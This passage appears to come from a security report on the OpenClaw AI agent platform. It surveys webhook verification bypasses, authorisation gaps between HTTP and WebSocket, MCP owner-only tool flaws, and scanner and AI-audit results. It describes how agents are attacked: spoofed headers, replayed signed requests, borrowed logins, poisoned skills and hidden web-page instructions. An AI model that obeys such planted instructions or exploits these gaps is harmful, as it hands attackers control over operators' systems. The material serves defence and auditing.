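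Webhook signing has no single standard. Services differ in what they sign and how, so each adapter needs its own verification code, and HTTP delivers messages whether or not they are signed. Suwansathit and colleagues found ten advisories in the February set in which OpenClaw accepted webhook messages without properly verifying them, including messages from Slack, Discord, Matrix, Twilio and the telephone service Telnyx. The Telnyx adapter had no signature check, and the Telegram adapter skipped its check when it shouldn't have.

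The Twilio adapter skipped the signature check by design. Developers who test a webhook on their own computer often use ngrok, a program that gives a local service a temporary public address and relays requests to it. Twilio's signature covers the public address, but the adapter sees only a local one, so the signature check fails. OpenClaw offered a setting that accepted such requests if they arrived over loopback. Everything that ngrok relays arrives over loopback, so the setting, which the documentation called only "less secure", let anyone on the internet send messages in Twilio's name.

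OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) describes a better solution, which OpenClaw adopted in version 2026.2.14. The developers had dropped the signature check because of a mismatch, when they only needed to give it the right input. With the setting on, the adapter now verifies the signature using the public address in the headers that ngrok adds.

Few operators were at risk from this flaw, because the telephone plug-in is optional, the setting was off by default, and the webhook had to be reachable from outside. Suwansathit and colleagues write that exceptions of this type effectively disabled the check in production. That may be true of some of the ten, but the advisory describes the Twilio exception as a development aid.

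Forwarded headers are also a risk, because callers, not just proxies, can write them. In an earlier flaw in the same plug-in, the signature check relied on these headers no matter who had sent them. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* entry describes the fix, which ignores forwarded headers unless the operator has explicitly marked the proxy as trusted. Operators who couldn't update could have their proxy delete forwarded headers that came from outside.

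A valid signature also doesn't prove that a message is new, because someone who has obtained a signed request can send it again and the signature will still match. OpenClaw tried to catch these repeats by remembering an identifier from each request, but according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026), it took the identifier from a header that the signature didn't cover. Changing that header made an old request look new, so an agent that acts on phone calls could have done the same job twice. The fix ties the identifier to the authenticated part of the request.

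Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared interface for verifying webhooks, with a common set of tests that every adapter must pass. This seems more realistic than one shared function because the signatures differ so much. The tests could send each adapter an unsigned message, a message altered after signing and a repeated message, and check that it rejects all three.

### HTTP requests that borrow someone else's login

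OpenClaw's gateway supports both WebSocket and HTTP. A WebSocket client logs in once and keeps the connection open, while each HTTP request must include proof of identity. Several flaws arose where the developers tried to apply trust established through one protocol to the other.

The clearest case involves the canvas, an area where the agent shows the user pages and other content. GCVE's *GHSA-VVJH-F6P9-5VCF* (2026) reproduces a report (ZDI-CAN-29311) from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses security flaws. The gateway accepted a canvas request without a valid token if the request came from a private IP address and a client at that address had an authenticated WebSocket connection.

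Colleagues in an office, users of a VPN, or containers on one machine may all reach a server through the same IP address. Once one of them had logged in, the others could open the canvas without logging in and see whatever the agent was showing in that session. According to the report, the flaw affects only gateways that accept connections from the network. But the same rule covered loopback addresses, so other programs on the operator's machine could presumably have opened the canvas too.

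OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.19. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) says the maintainers received the report on 20 February, so either that version came out later than its number suggests or somebody had already reported the flaw. To spare users a second login, a platform can give the browser a short-lived credential after the WebSocket login and require it with each canvas request.

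Pairing had a related flaw as late as May. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Authentication Bypass by Spoofing in OpenClaw* (2026), the control page's pairing process checked whether a caller was local using information the caller could fake, so a user with limited rights on a nearby network could get a lasting device token with admin rights. This is worse than the canvas flaw because the access outlasts the original connection.

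The gateway also has an HTTP interface that imitates OpenAI's, so programs written for OpenAI's models can use OpenClaw without changes. Central code checks the caller's scopes before any WebSocket operation, but requests to the HTTP interface bypassed it. CIRCL's *GHSA-68F8-9MHJ-H2MP* (2026), an entry in the database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a caller who could answer approval requests but had no read scope. The gateway rejected this caller's request to list the available models over WebSocket but allowed it over HTTP. The leak was minor, and version 2026.3.24 fixed it.

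A more serious gap in the same interface lasted until June. A program can request a model other than the configured one (a model override). OpenClaw reserves some of these overrides for admins, presumably because the choice of model affects both the bill and which company receives the text. OSV's *CVE-2026-62186* (2026) records that before version 2026.6.8, less trusted callers could bypass this restriction through HTTP. It rates the flaw's severity as high (7.2). The March flaw was a good reason to compare every function of the HTTP interface with its WebSocket equivalent, which might have revealed this flaw too.

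Some services next to the gateway had no login. GCVE (2026) describes a local service for controlling the sandbox's browser that accepted requests without the gateway's authentication until version 2026.2.14. A program on the same machine could use it to read cookies from sites where the browser was logged in. Suwansathit and colleagues also list a remote-desktop view of the sandbox that anyone with network access to the machine could open. A reviewer who reads only the gateway's code would miss both, so it helps to start the platform and list every port its processes listen on.

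### What MCP requires

An MCP server provides tools to the platform. It may be a local program that the platform starts and exchanges text with directly, or a service that the platform reaches over HTTP. MCP's developers identify each version of the specification by date, and the platform and server agree on a version when they connect, so a reviewer should check the server against the version it uses.

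The November 2025 version of the MCP specification makes authorisation optional. If a server uses HTTP and supports authorisation, it should follow the specification's rules, which build on OAuth, a widely used system that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. A local server should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts. An MCP server with no login can therefore comply with the standard, so an operator can't tell who may use a server's tools from the fact that it supports MCP.

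When a server uses authorisation, the client must state which server it wants a token for, and that server is the token's audience. A server must reject tokens issued for any other audience, and it must not pass a client's token on to another service. If a notes server accepted tokens meant for a calendar server, whoever ran the calendar server could use an operator's token to read that operator's notes. OpenClaw's gateway token had no comparable protection when the platform sent it to the wrong address.

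The specification also states that the application running the agent should get the user's explicit consent before it calls a tool or shares the user's data, but that the protocol can't enforce this. A server receives only the request, which doesn't show whether a person agreed to it, so the consent is only as reliable as the platform's approval prompts.

MCP is stricter about browser connections than the WebSocket standard, which only recommends checking the origin header. MCP requires servers that use HTTP to make this check, so a local MCP server that skipped it would violate the protocol.

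Developers can also get the details of OAuth wrong. In the variant that MCP requires, the program generates a secret at the start of a sign-in, sends only a scrambled form of it through the browser, and finally sends the secret itself directly to the service. This stops somebody who intercepts the browser traffic from completing the sign-in. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Client PKCE Verifier Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports that OpenClaw exposed sensitive data in the web address that opens the sign-in page, and the title identifies that data as the secret. Sending the secret along with its scrambled form removes the protection. The flaw, CVE-2026-3691, has a severity of 5.3 and requires the user to start a sign-in. It concerns OpenClaw's use of OAuth in general, which may not involve MCP.

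### OpenClaw's own MCP service

MCP doesn't define an owner, so OpenClaw had to write and enforce its own rule for the owner-only tools in its local MCP service. The April 2026 fix for CVE-2026-44118 stopped callers from declaring themselves the owner, but the service later needed at least one more fix.

*CVE-2026-53818* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.24. Callers who weren't the owner could bypass both the owner-only rule and the checks that plug-ins run before a tool call. A plug-in installed to block dangerous calls would not have checked calls made this way.

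OpenClaw also lets outside services start an agent run through a webhook if they present a special token, which should give them much less authority than the owner has. Corgea lists CVE-2026-53814, rated 8.4, in which such a run could choose a built-in command-line program as its backend. The platform then gave that program the owner's authority over the MCP tools. The token check worked, but the platform didn't check how the run had started before granting that authority.

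CVE-2026-62195, the owner-only flaw, first appeared in version 2026.5.20, and OSV's *CVE-2026-62195* (2026) rates it 8.7. Operators who updated promptly from an early May version introduced the flaw into their systems, though the older versions had flaws of their own, so this isn't an argument against updating. The new flaw suggests that the project either had no test that tried each owner-only tool as a non-owner, or had one that didn't cover every route to the service.

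Such a test takes little work to write. It needs one caller of each type the platform recognises (the owner, a paired device with limited scopes, a webhook run and a child session), and each caller should try every tool over every connection. The expected results can come from one table of permissions, so a new route that skips the permission check fails the test before release.

MCP doesn't specify how to store the credentials that these connections use. Ying and colleagues describe API keys and other sensitive data in unencrypted files on OpenClaw installations, and Suwansathit and colleagues found Telegram bot tokens in OpenClaw's debug logs. Logs are a particular risk because people attach them to bug reports. File permissions can stop other users of the machine from reading these files, but not an unsandboxed agent. To keep a key from the agent, the operator has to run the agent's tools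 in a sandbox that doesn't contain the file and let the gateway make the calls that need the key.

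## Testing a platform: code scans, expert audits and AI-driven searches

In early June 2026, OpenClaw's repository held 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, according to Zhang and colleagues. No reviewer can read that much code by hand and check who is making each call, which file it will open and what resources it will use. Scanners, AI agents and other people's audits can narrow the search, but they examine different things. A scanner analyzes code without running it, a penetration tester attacks a running copy, and a configuration audit covers only the settings. A report that a platform is clean therefore means little unless the reader knows what the assessor examined.

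### How ClawAudit searches code

Static analysis means searching source code for patterns that are often unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used two common tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep compares code with templates. CodeQL turns a program into a kind of database that users can query, for example to find which functions call which. ClawAudit adds 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for mistakes typical of agent platforms.

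One query looks for code that builds a file path from pieces of text, where the name of one piece, such as "filename" or "requested", suggests that it came from outside the platform. The query reports a finding if the surrounding function contains no call that would keep the path inside a permitted folder. It can't determine where the value came from, so it also flags a "filename" that the platform generated.

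ClawAudit's rules are based on 229 OpenClaw advisories published before 1 April 2026. The researchers collected 217 later advisories only after finishing the rules, and they ran the final test once. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that a tool finds. Semgrep's roughly 2,815 standard rules found 21.7% of the later flaws, and CodeQL's 104 standard security queries found 13.8%. Adding ClawAudit raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. Recall on the older advisories was similar (65.5% and 79.0%), so the rules also detect flaws other than those they were based on.

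The standard rules do badly partly because they were written for ordinary web applications. Another reason may be that OpenClaw already uses the tools itself. OpenClaw writes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that CodeQL, Semgrep and OpenAI's Codex Security check code before the developers merge it. A flaw that a standard rule catches at that stage never reaches users, so it never becomes an advisory and can't appear in the benchmark. Running the same rules on OpenClaw again probably won't find much.

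The results vary a lot by type of flaw. These figures cover all 446 advisories, including the ones the researchers used to write the rules.

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep: standard, then with ClawAudit | CodeQL: standard, then with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a symbolic link | 15 | 0%, 87% | 20%, 87% |
| Time-of-check to time-of-use | 10 | 10%, 90% | 30%, 90% |
| Path traversal | 31 | 16%, 84% | 16%, 81% |
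| Incorrect authorisation | 77 | 23%, 58% | 9%, 81% |
| Resource exhaustion | 17 | 47%, 71% | 18%, 88% |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 13%, 38% | 13%, 50% |

A symbolic-link flaw follows a recognisable pattern in which the code opens a path without first checking where it leads. Only a person who knows what a denylist is for can see that an entry is missing, because the code looks the same either way. CodeQL does better than Semgrep on authorisation because developers often put the check in a separate helper function, and the CodeQL queries can recognise a call to one.

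All of this evidence comes from OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on other platforms but haven't tried them on any.

### What the recall and precision figures mean

The recall figures are generous because the study counts a flaw as found if ClawAudit reports anything in any file that the developers later changed to fix it, even if the finding concerned a different line and a different problem. Fixes often move code around, so a stricter rule would have missed some real detections, but this rule also counts coincidental matches.

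A rough calculation suggests how many detections could be due to chance. On the June version of OpenClaw, Semgrep with ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings outside test files, or about one for every five files in the repository. If the findings were spread evenly, a fix that changed three files would count as a detection about half the time by chance. Findings cluster, which lowers the odds, but security fixes also tend to change files that handle paths, commands and connections, where the rules report the most findings, which raises them. Adding rules produces more chance matches, so part of the improvement over the standard rules may be luck.

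The benchmark has no comparison files without known flaws, so it can't settle the matter. Running the same rules on the repaired code would help, since a finding that remains after the repair was probably unrelated to the flaw.

Precision, the share of findings that are correct, was much lower. One person checked 25 findings from each tool on the June code and judged three from each correct, or 6 of 50 (12%). With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. A finding counted as correct as long as the code matched the pattern its rule describes. One of the six came from a rule about sandboxes that are off by default, which OpenClaw documents as a deliberate choice.

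A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 3,473 Semgrep findings would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Roughly seven of every eight findings would be false alarms. The proportion may be higher across the full list, because the researchers spread their sample over the different rules. The rules with the most findings make up much of the list, and none of their sampled findings were correct.

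All six correct findings came from narrow rules, including one for authorisation functions that allow access by default and one for requests to addresses supplied from outside. A reviewer who checks the findings from narrow rules first should get most of the benefit in a small part of the time.

The reviewer should also confirm that every query in the scan finished, because the list of findings looks the same whether a query found nothing or its results are missing. On the June code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries had not finished after four hours each, including those for command injection and requests to forged addresses.

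### Costs and flaws that a clean scan can miss

ClawAudit only reads code, so it does not cover most resource exhaustion, and the 88% in the table applies only to cases with a visible fix. The hypothetical scheduled task that cost $86.40 a day, for example, has no faulty line of code. Its cost comes from the schedule, the prompt length and the price per token, which a scanner does not check together. The rule about missing size limits, which are visible in code, was among those that produced many findings but no correct ones in the sample.

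Some vendors reduce scan results to a single grade, which hides these limits. SpiderRating's *OpenClaw 2026.3.1 Security Evaluation* scanned 3,566 source files, gave that version 10 out of 10 for security and called the code clean. But Snyk's *openclaw@0.0.1 vulnerabilities* reports that the command allowlist matched paths too broadly in every version before 2026.3.12. Version 2026.3.12 also fixed the critical flaw that let background programs declare their own scopes. The scanner evidently found no code that matched its known patterns, but the platform still had at least two serious permission flaws.

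### Looking for the same check at every entry point

A person reading code can look for places where a security check is missing, a task that scanners handle badly. In northecho-dev's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, the security researcher Christopher Lusk describes a month spent looking for such gaps. For each security check, Lusk listed the entry points that handle the same data and looked for the check at each one. This led to 18 advisories across nine projects. When Lusk wrote the account, maintainers had accepted and fixed six and closed two as disputed or intended behaviour, and most of the others were still in private discussion.

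Two of the OpenClaw findings came from reading the project's latest security fixes and looking for the same mistake elsewhere. OpenClaw's record suggests that this works so well because a fix can miss other instances of the same mistake. The developers fixed declared scopes on one kind of connection but not on another, and they needed three attempts to cover every program that runs scripts. A reviewer can therefore reasonably start by assuming that a published fix missed the same mistake nearby.

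The method also suits the flaws where ClawAudit is weakest. For the ten advisories with the catalogue's label for a missing authorisation check, ClawAudit's recall was only 50% with Semgrep and 40% with CodeQL.

Lusk found no flaws in two of the nine projects, CrewAI and IronClaw. IronClaw follows OpenClaw's architecture but is written in the programming language Rust, and Lusk credits the language for the result. That seems too strong, because nine projects in a month leaves about three days for each, which isn't long enough to establish that a platform is free of flaws. Rust prevents many memory errors, but it doesn't stop a developer from trusting data that a caller controls. The security company 360 found such a flaw in another assistant written in Rust, whose limit on login attempts identified callers by a header they could write themselves.

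### Trail of Bits' review of OpenClaw

In its OpenClaw review, Trail of Bits searched for flaws with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and its reviewers then checked the results themselves. According to ClawBeat, 2 of the 24 confirmed flaws were high severity, 16 were medium, 6 were low and none was critical. The flaws were spread over 27 private advisories.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme that included this review. Before a finding reaches a maintainer, an engineer reproduces the evidence, compares it with the project's documentation and threat model, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity. OpenAI says these checks are necessary because the models produce many false positives.

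Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* recounts the programme's first week, in June 2026, on 19 other open-source projects. Three techniques worked well:

- **Fuzzing** feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for failures. A model built the equipment for this in under a day, which the company estimates would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks.
- **Variant search** takes a flaw that is already public and looks for the same mistake in other code, much as Lusk did by hand.
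- **Differential testing** gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and investigates any difference.

Differential testing would suit an agent platform with several interfaces to the same functions. OpenClaw's gateway once refused a caller's request for the list of models over WebSocket but allowed it over HTTP. A test that compared the two responses would have exposed this even if no one had suspected a problem with the model list.

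This kind of review can also find resource flaws. In aiohttp, a networking library, the engineers found limits that took effect only after the program had already stored an attacker's data in memory. OpenClaw's media downloads had the same flaw.

Trail of Bits reports that, without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. Written threat models and severity criteria for the specific project helped most. Reviewers can therefore reuse the trust model they write at the start as instructions for an AI search.

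The OpenClaw results look milder than earlier ones. Only 2 of the 24 flaws (8%) were high severity, whereas a third of the advisories in OpenClawBench were high or critical. The code may have improved by the summer, but the engineers also correct inflated ratings, so stricter scoring probably explains some of the difference.

The parties have an interest in the review's outcome. OpenAI makes the models and the coding agent used in the review, supports OpenClaw and employs its founder, Peter Steinberger. ClawBeat's figures come from OpenClaw's own account. These connections are a reason not to treat "no critical findings" as an independent verdict on the platform. They don't cast doubt on the 24 flaws, which OpenClaw had no reason to invent.

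### What 360 and AISLE found with AI agents

360 Vulnerability Research Institute used its own AI agent to search OpenClaw and ten derivatives, some built on OpenClaw's code and others written separately along similar lines. According to the institute, the agent builds a threat model, follows data from one file to another and compares bundled components with known flaws. The institute confirmed 23 flaws: 2 critical, 10 high and 11 medium. Nanobot had seven, OpenClaw had four, three other products had two each and the remaining six had one each.

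Eight of the 23 flaws (35%) concerned authentication, authorisation or access control. That is about the same share as in OpenClaw's advisories and in its users' complaints, though with so few flaws the close match is partly chance. Uneven testing effort could explain Nanobot's large share of the flaws, so that share isn't good evidence that Nanobot is the least safe of the platforms.

AISLE, another security company, searched OpenClaw for flaws soon after the platform became popular. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company's AI system found 15 of the first 73 published flaws in about two weeks. One was rated critical, nine high and five moderate. Most let someone bypass a check on who may reach the agent. The critical flaw was in the allowlist for voice calls, which accepted callers with no number and, for other callers, compared only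 the end of the number.

AISLE's 15 advisories were 21% of OpenClaw's total in mid-February. They would be about 3% of the 470 published by mid-April, although AISLE had already reported others by the time of the article. AISLE was the largest single source in the project's first weeks, which shows that its tool finds real flaws quickly. The hundreds of later advisories suggest that it also missed many, though AISLE's share doesn't measure how many.

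Both companies had a tool to promote. Fort co-founded AISLE, which was selling its analyser at the time and was bought by the AI company Cohere in November 2026. 360 repeatedly praises its institute's own agent in its report. More importantly for a reviewer, both companies published their confirmed flaws but not how many candidates they rejected or how long the checking took, so nobody can compare their precision with ClawAudit's 12%. Zhang and colleagues also tested their own tool, but they published its false alarms, rules and benchmark.

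OpenClaw's maintainers receive security reports that people haven't checked enough. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 private security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed critical severity, it published only 14. The maintainers judge validity by their own trust model, so some rejected reports may describe behaviour that would worry an operator. Even so, anyone who reviews a platform with AI help should expect to discard a large share of the model's findings, especially the most alarming ones.

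### Penetration tests and closed products

A company that sells a proprietary agent can require code reviews and strict release procedures, so it might make fewer mistakes than a fast-growing open-source project. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research could check this in 2025 when they tested the coding assistant and the hosted agent-building service whose trust problems were discussed earlier.

The testers had the coding assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they worked on a separate copy to avoid affecting customers. They believe a determined outsider could have reached the same results more slowly. In both products, they ran their own commands on the machines that hosted the agent, and the isolation was too weak to contain them.

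The coding assistant checked commands against a list of permitted ones and a list of forbidden ones, but it only compared text, and a command that matched the permitted list could skip the check against the forbidden list. OpenClaw's command policy failed for much the same reason. The assistant's developers had also relied on monitoring that had worked for the company's other applications, but it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and looked like ordinary traffic.

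Testing a running system can reveal this kind of failure better than a code scan, because the damage depended on three separate parts, the command filter, the container and the monitoring, all failing together.

The tests show that a closed product can have the same types of flaw as an open one. They can't show whether closed products have fewer flaws, because two products are too small a sample and the paper gives no count of flaws to compare. Operators can also check much less themselves when the code is private and the vendor decides what to publish, so it makes sense to ask the vendor for the scope and date of its last penetration test and for evidence that somebody tested the repairs.

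The results of a penetration test apply only to the configuration tested. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had given the agents administrator rights and broad command access and had switched off guardrails and sandboxing. OpenClaw objects that the study presented the results as what ordinary users get. The objection is fair about administrator rights, but OpenClaw's defaults also leave the sandbox off and let commands run without approval, so parts of the set-up were closer to an ordinary installation than OpenClaw implies.

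Some protections are hard to test. In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues listed six areas of OpenClaw, including authorisation and the file system, that formal verification was supposed to cover. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code or a design meets a specification. The repository that held the work was no longer available, and the details remained unknown. Reviewers shouldn't count a proof as evidence of a platform's security if they can't read it.

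### The built-in audit and MITRE's investigation

OpenClaw's built-in audit command takes minutes and requires no knowledge of the code, so it is a good place for an operator to start. According to a copy of the documentation at OpenClaw Lab, the command warns when somebody has configured a Docker sandbox but left sandboxing off, and when the gateway's HTTP interface is open without a shared secret. OpenClaw's documentation also lists warnings about allowlists that rely on changeable names on several chat services, and about plug-ins whose installed version no longer matches the recorded one. Cloud Security Alliance notes that the command also flags credential folders that other users of the machine can read.

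These warnings are useful, especially the first, which catches a particularly dangerous mistake because the operator wrongly believes there is a sandbox. But the audit checks the operator's settings, not how the platform's code applies them. With the Nextcloud flaw, for example, an operator could list only permanent account IDs and the adapter would still admit strangers whose display names matched those IDs. A more thorough mode scans the code of installed plug-ins and skills, but not the platform's own code.

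In February, MITRE (2026) matched four public OpenClaw cases with entries in ATLAS, its catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. The cases were control pages exposed to the internet, a poisoned skill, the flaw CVE-2026-25253, and a web page whose hidden instructions gave an attacker lasting control. MITRE calls them incidents, but security researchers discovered or demonstrated all four. MITRE also added seven techniques to the catalogue.

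This is more useful as a source of scenarios for a penetration test than as a way to check whether a particular version is safe, since it was not a code review. The most common techniques were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to the agent's own settings. MITRE lists countermeasures for most of its entries, but it still had none to recommend for malicious links, sandbox escapes and changes to the agent's settings. For the rest, it most often recommends guardrails, which are safety filters around the model, and then, less often, limits on which tools an agent may use after reading untrusted material.

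### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the quick steps, because they often reveal a problem serious enough to fix first. If the audit shows that a platform accepts messages from anyone, or that its version has a known critical flaw, the reviewer can have that fixed before starting a week of code review. Reading the code around recent fixes comes before scanning because it takes less time and focuses on permission mistakes, the most common type of flaw in OpenClaw's record.

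| Step | Work | What a clean result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the version, the trusted parties and the settings, then run the platform's own audit | That the code obeys the settings |
| 2 | Compare the version with the published advisories | That anyone has searched the rest of the code, or that the developers publish every flaw they fix |
| 3 | For each recent fix, look for the same missing check at the other entry points | That the existing checks test the right thing, or that the platform has every check it needs |
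| 4 | Run a scanner, starting with narrow rules written for agent platforms | That lists are complete and permissions match the operator's intent, or that every query finished |
| 5 | Have an AI model search the gateway, adapters and command policy, and reproduce each finding | That the model read all the relevant code or understood the trust model |
| 6 | Test a disposable copy that has no real accounts or credentials | That other settings, plug-ins and workloads are safe |

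For the last step, the reviewer needs permission from the machine's owner and a small spending limit with the model provider, in case the platform's own cap fails. This is the only step that measures resource use directly. It should include a task that fails halfway, one that somebody cancels and several that start at once, because clean-up and budgets tend to go wrong in those cases. An expert audit can replace steps 3 to 6 for an organisation that can pay for one, but the reviewer should ask which components it covered, because a list of confirmed flaws doesn't show which parts of the code the auditors didn't read.

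A test result applies only to the version tested. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 commits, or recorded code changes, by 26 August, about nine months after the project began. At more than 250 commits a day, an audit can be thousands of changes out of date within a month. A reviewer should record the exact version tested and, after each update, repeat the tests on any component that changed. A test that runs automatically before each release is more useful than a longer report, because it continues to check the platform after the report is out of date.

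## Fixing flaws and updating every copy

A fix protects an operator only if it closes every route to the flaw and reaches the copy of the program that the operator runs. Shen and colleagues checked what developers had done about the 221 flaws in their collection, which predates OpenClaw. Developers had tried to repair 159 of them, taking a median of 11 days. But attackers could still exploit 43 of those (27%), and another 12 were safe only if users configured the application correctly. In 24 of the 43, the developers had filtered dangerous input but missed some of it. In 17, they had only published a warning or moved the code into a package labelled experimental.

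### Whether the fix covers every route

A repair can fix the one place where somebody found the flaw, every place with the same mistake, or the design that allowed the mistake. OpenClaw's developers fixed one place when they stopped the Nextcloud adapter from matching senders by display name. If they had searched all the adapters for changeable names, they would probably have found the Nextcloud room names, which later needed a separate advisory. Fixing the design would have required them to stop letting each adapter's developer choose which field to match.

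Advisories often don't make clear how complete a fix is. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested an example in PraisonAI, an agent framework that is supposed to run local tool files only if the operator has enabled them. The fix for CVE-2026-40287 added this check to two of the code paths that load tools but missed a third. Garware disabled local tools, then tried a harmless file on one of the fixed paths and on the missed one.

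| PraisonAI version | Route in the original report | Route that the fix missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Ran the file | Ran the file |
| 4.6.31 | Refused | Ran the file |
| 4.6.32 | Refused | Refused |

Anyone who repeated only the original test on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was gone. The missed route later received its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334. This was the only one of Garware's six cases to include a test of a second route, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

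A broken test can also make a flaw look fixed. If the tool loader fails on every file, it fails on the forbidden one too. Garware therefore tested each route again with local tools switched on, and counted a refusal only if the same file then ran. Similarly, a reviewer testing a scope check can confirm that an admin can still use the command that the check denies to a caller with fewer rights.

*SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of AI coding agents on security flaws, describes similar gaps in the agents' repairs. An agent might protect one operation but leave another open, and its own tests could miss the gap if a different check rejected the test request. A good test therefore confirms which check rejected the request. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed several patches, recommends also testing that normal functions still work and that the patch has introduced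 no new flaw. OpenClaw introduced such a flaw when it hardened its approvals by rewriting commands, which changed what some commands did.

The fixed version listed in a public record may also be wrong. The advisory record for the first PraisonAI flaw lists 4.5.139, but Garware found the new check only from 4.5.140 onwards. The official record for a file-writing flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, gave no fixed version. Outside databases listed every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe, based on inference, but version 1.11.0 still failed Garware's test. Version 1.11.1 passed.

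Reading the code change is more reliable than trusting a version number, but more than a fifth of OpenClaw's advisories had no code change that Zhang and colleagues could find. Those flaws may well be fixed, but an outsider would have trouble confirming it.

### One repair at a time, or a new design

Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw enforces trust separately in each layer and at each point where the code calls a sensitive function. Each of these points needs its own correct check, and new features keep adding more points.

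The researchers propose the remedies discussed earlier, a single policy point and shared checks for sender identity and webhooks in the chat adapters. The adapter checks require no new technology. The researchers consider the main change organisational, because the project would have to require every new adapter to use the shared checks.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) also calls for developers to move from isolated patches to systematic defences. It presents a framework and a research agenda but no experiments, so it doesn't help establish whether a redesign would work better.

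Repairing flaws as they are found has clear advantages over a redesign. A small patch can be ready within days, and a regression test, which checks every later version for the same flaw, helps keep it from returning. A redesign can take months, leaving known flaws open in the meantime, and may break plug-ins that people rely on. Small patches also suit stable releases, which receive security fixes but few new features. OpenClaw released the fixes from the Trail of Bits review for both its July and August versions, apparently so that operators could stay on the older one.

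Some patches amount to a partial redesign. OpenClaw once passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so a setting could give the sandbox access to sensitive parts of the host machine. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6, but it relies on a list of forbidden folders that someone has to keep complete. The agent's settings tool had a similar list, which OpenClaw eventually had to replace.

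LangChain's experience with PALChain, which Shen and colleagues describe, is a better argument for redesign. This component solved problems by running Python code written by a model. After researchers showed that the code could run system commands, the developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers found ways around each new block, until a developer conceded that this kind of filter could never guarantee safety. But permitting only a short list of safe operations would have made the component much less useful. LangChain moved it to an experimental package with a warning to users, but the flaw remains.

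The rate of repeat flaws after a first fix could help settle the argument, if researchers date each flaw by when developers wrote the faulty code. Advisory dates are a poor guide because a first fix prompts people to look for similar mistakes. If most repeats are in code older than the fix, the developers missed some instances, and a thorough search should find the rest. If developers keep making the mistake in new code, a shared check is more likely to help.

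OpenClaw has had both kinds. The unprotected allowlist command dated from January, before the project fixed similar commands. But at least five of the permission flaws described earlier first appeared in versions 2026.3.22 to 2026.6.6, after OpenClaw had published many similar ones. Incorrect authorisation also stayed common after 1 April, while path traversal became much rarer.

This suggests that individual repairs may be enough for file paths but not for permissions. It isn't proof, since five flaws could be many or few depending on how many new entry points the developers added. A fairer test would be to move some adapters to the shared checks and compare their later flaws with those of the rest. Meanwhile, it makes sense to patch every flaw promptly and to build shared checks for sender identity and scopes first.

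### Products that contain or imitate OpenClaw

A fix to OpenClaw doesn't automatically reach products built on it. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute surveyed five typical examples of these products and found that they commonly run OpenClaw at the core and add their own features. After OpenClaw publishes a fix, each product's vendor has to notice it, package the new version, test it and release an update, which users then have to install. Vendors often get no advance warning. If they ship OpenClaw as a ready-built component, they can't easily patch it themselves. If they have customised its code, the new version may not work with their changes.

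OpenClaw fixed the canvas login flaw (ZDI-CAN-29311) in version 2026.2.19, but the latest version of one enterprise derivative still had it when the institute tested the product. The institute published its report on 19 May without naming the product or saying when it ran the test, so the product could have been up to about three months behind the fix. Users of any derivative should ask the vendor which OpenClaw version it contains, because the product's own version number won't match OpenClaw's advisories.

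The added features had their own flaws. One derivative's browser-control service accepted connections from any web page without a login. Another's email add-on saved attachments under whatever file name the sender chose, without checking that the file would stay in the intended folder. OpenClaw had already published advisories on both types of flaw, so vendors can use its advisories as a checklist for new code.

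Independent rewrites don't reuse the old code but can repeat its mistakes. One rewrite's filter for internal network addresses missed an alternative notation, as OpenClaw's had. Another assistant scanned add-ons for malicious code before running them but didn't scan files restored from a backup, which could overwrite the files it had already approved.

Li and colleagues at Hainan University list 30 projects that resemble OpenClaw. Of these, 22 are written in languages other than TypeScript and JavaScript, so their developers would have to rewrite a fix from OpenClaw even for an identical flaw.

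### How soon operators update and attackers arrive

There is little public data on how quickly people update. Techzine reports that most of the exposed OpenClaw instances SecurityScorecard found were running versions older than 2026.1.29, the release that fixed CVE-2026-25253 and two other serious flaws. On 9 February, eleven days after that release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had flagged 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine.

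Both reports cover only installations visible from the internet, whose operators may be less careful than average. They also describe a single moment, so they don't show how the proportion changed over the following weeks. For derivatives, 360's one outdated product is hardly enough for an estimate.

At OpenClaw's release rate up to version 2.0, an operator who updates once a month has about 14 releases to catch up on each time. Many people will put off updating, especially if an earlier update broke something.

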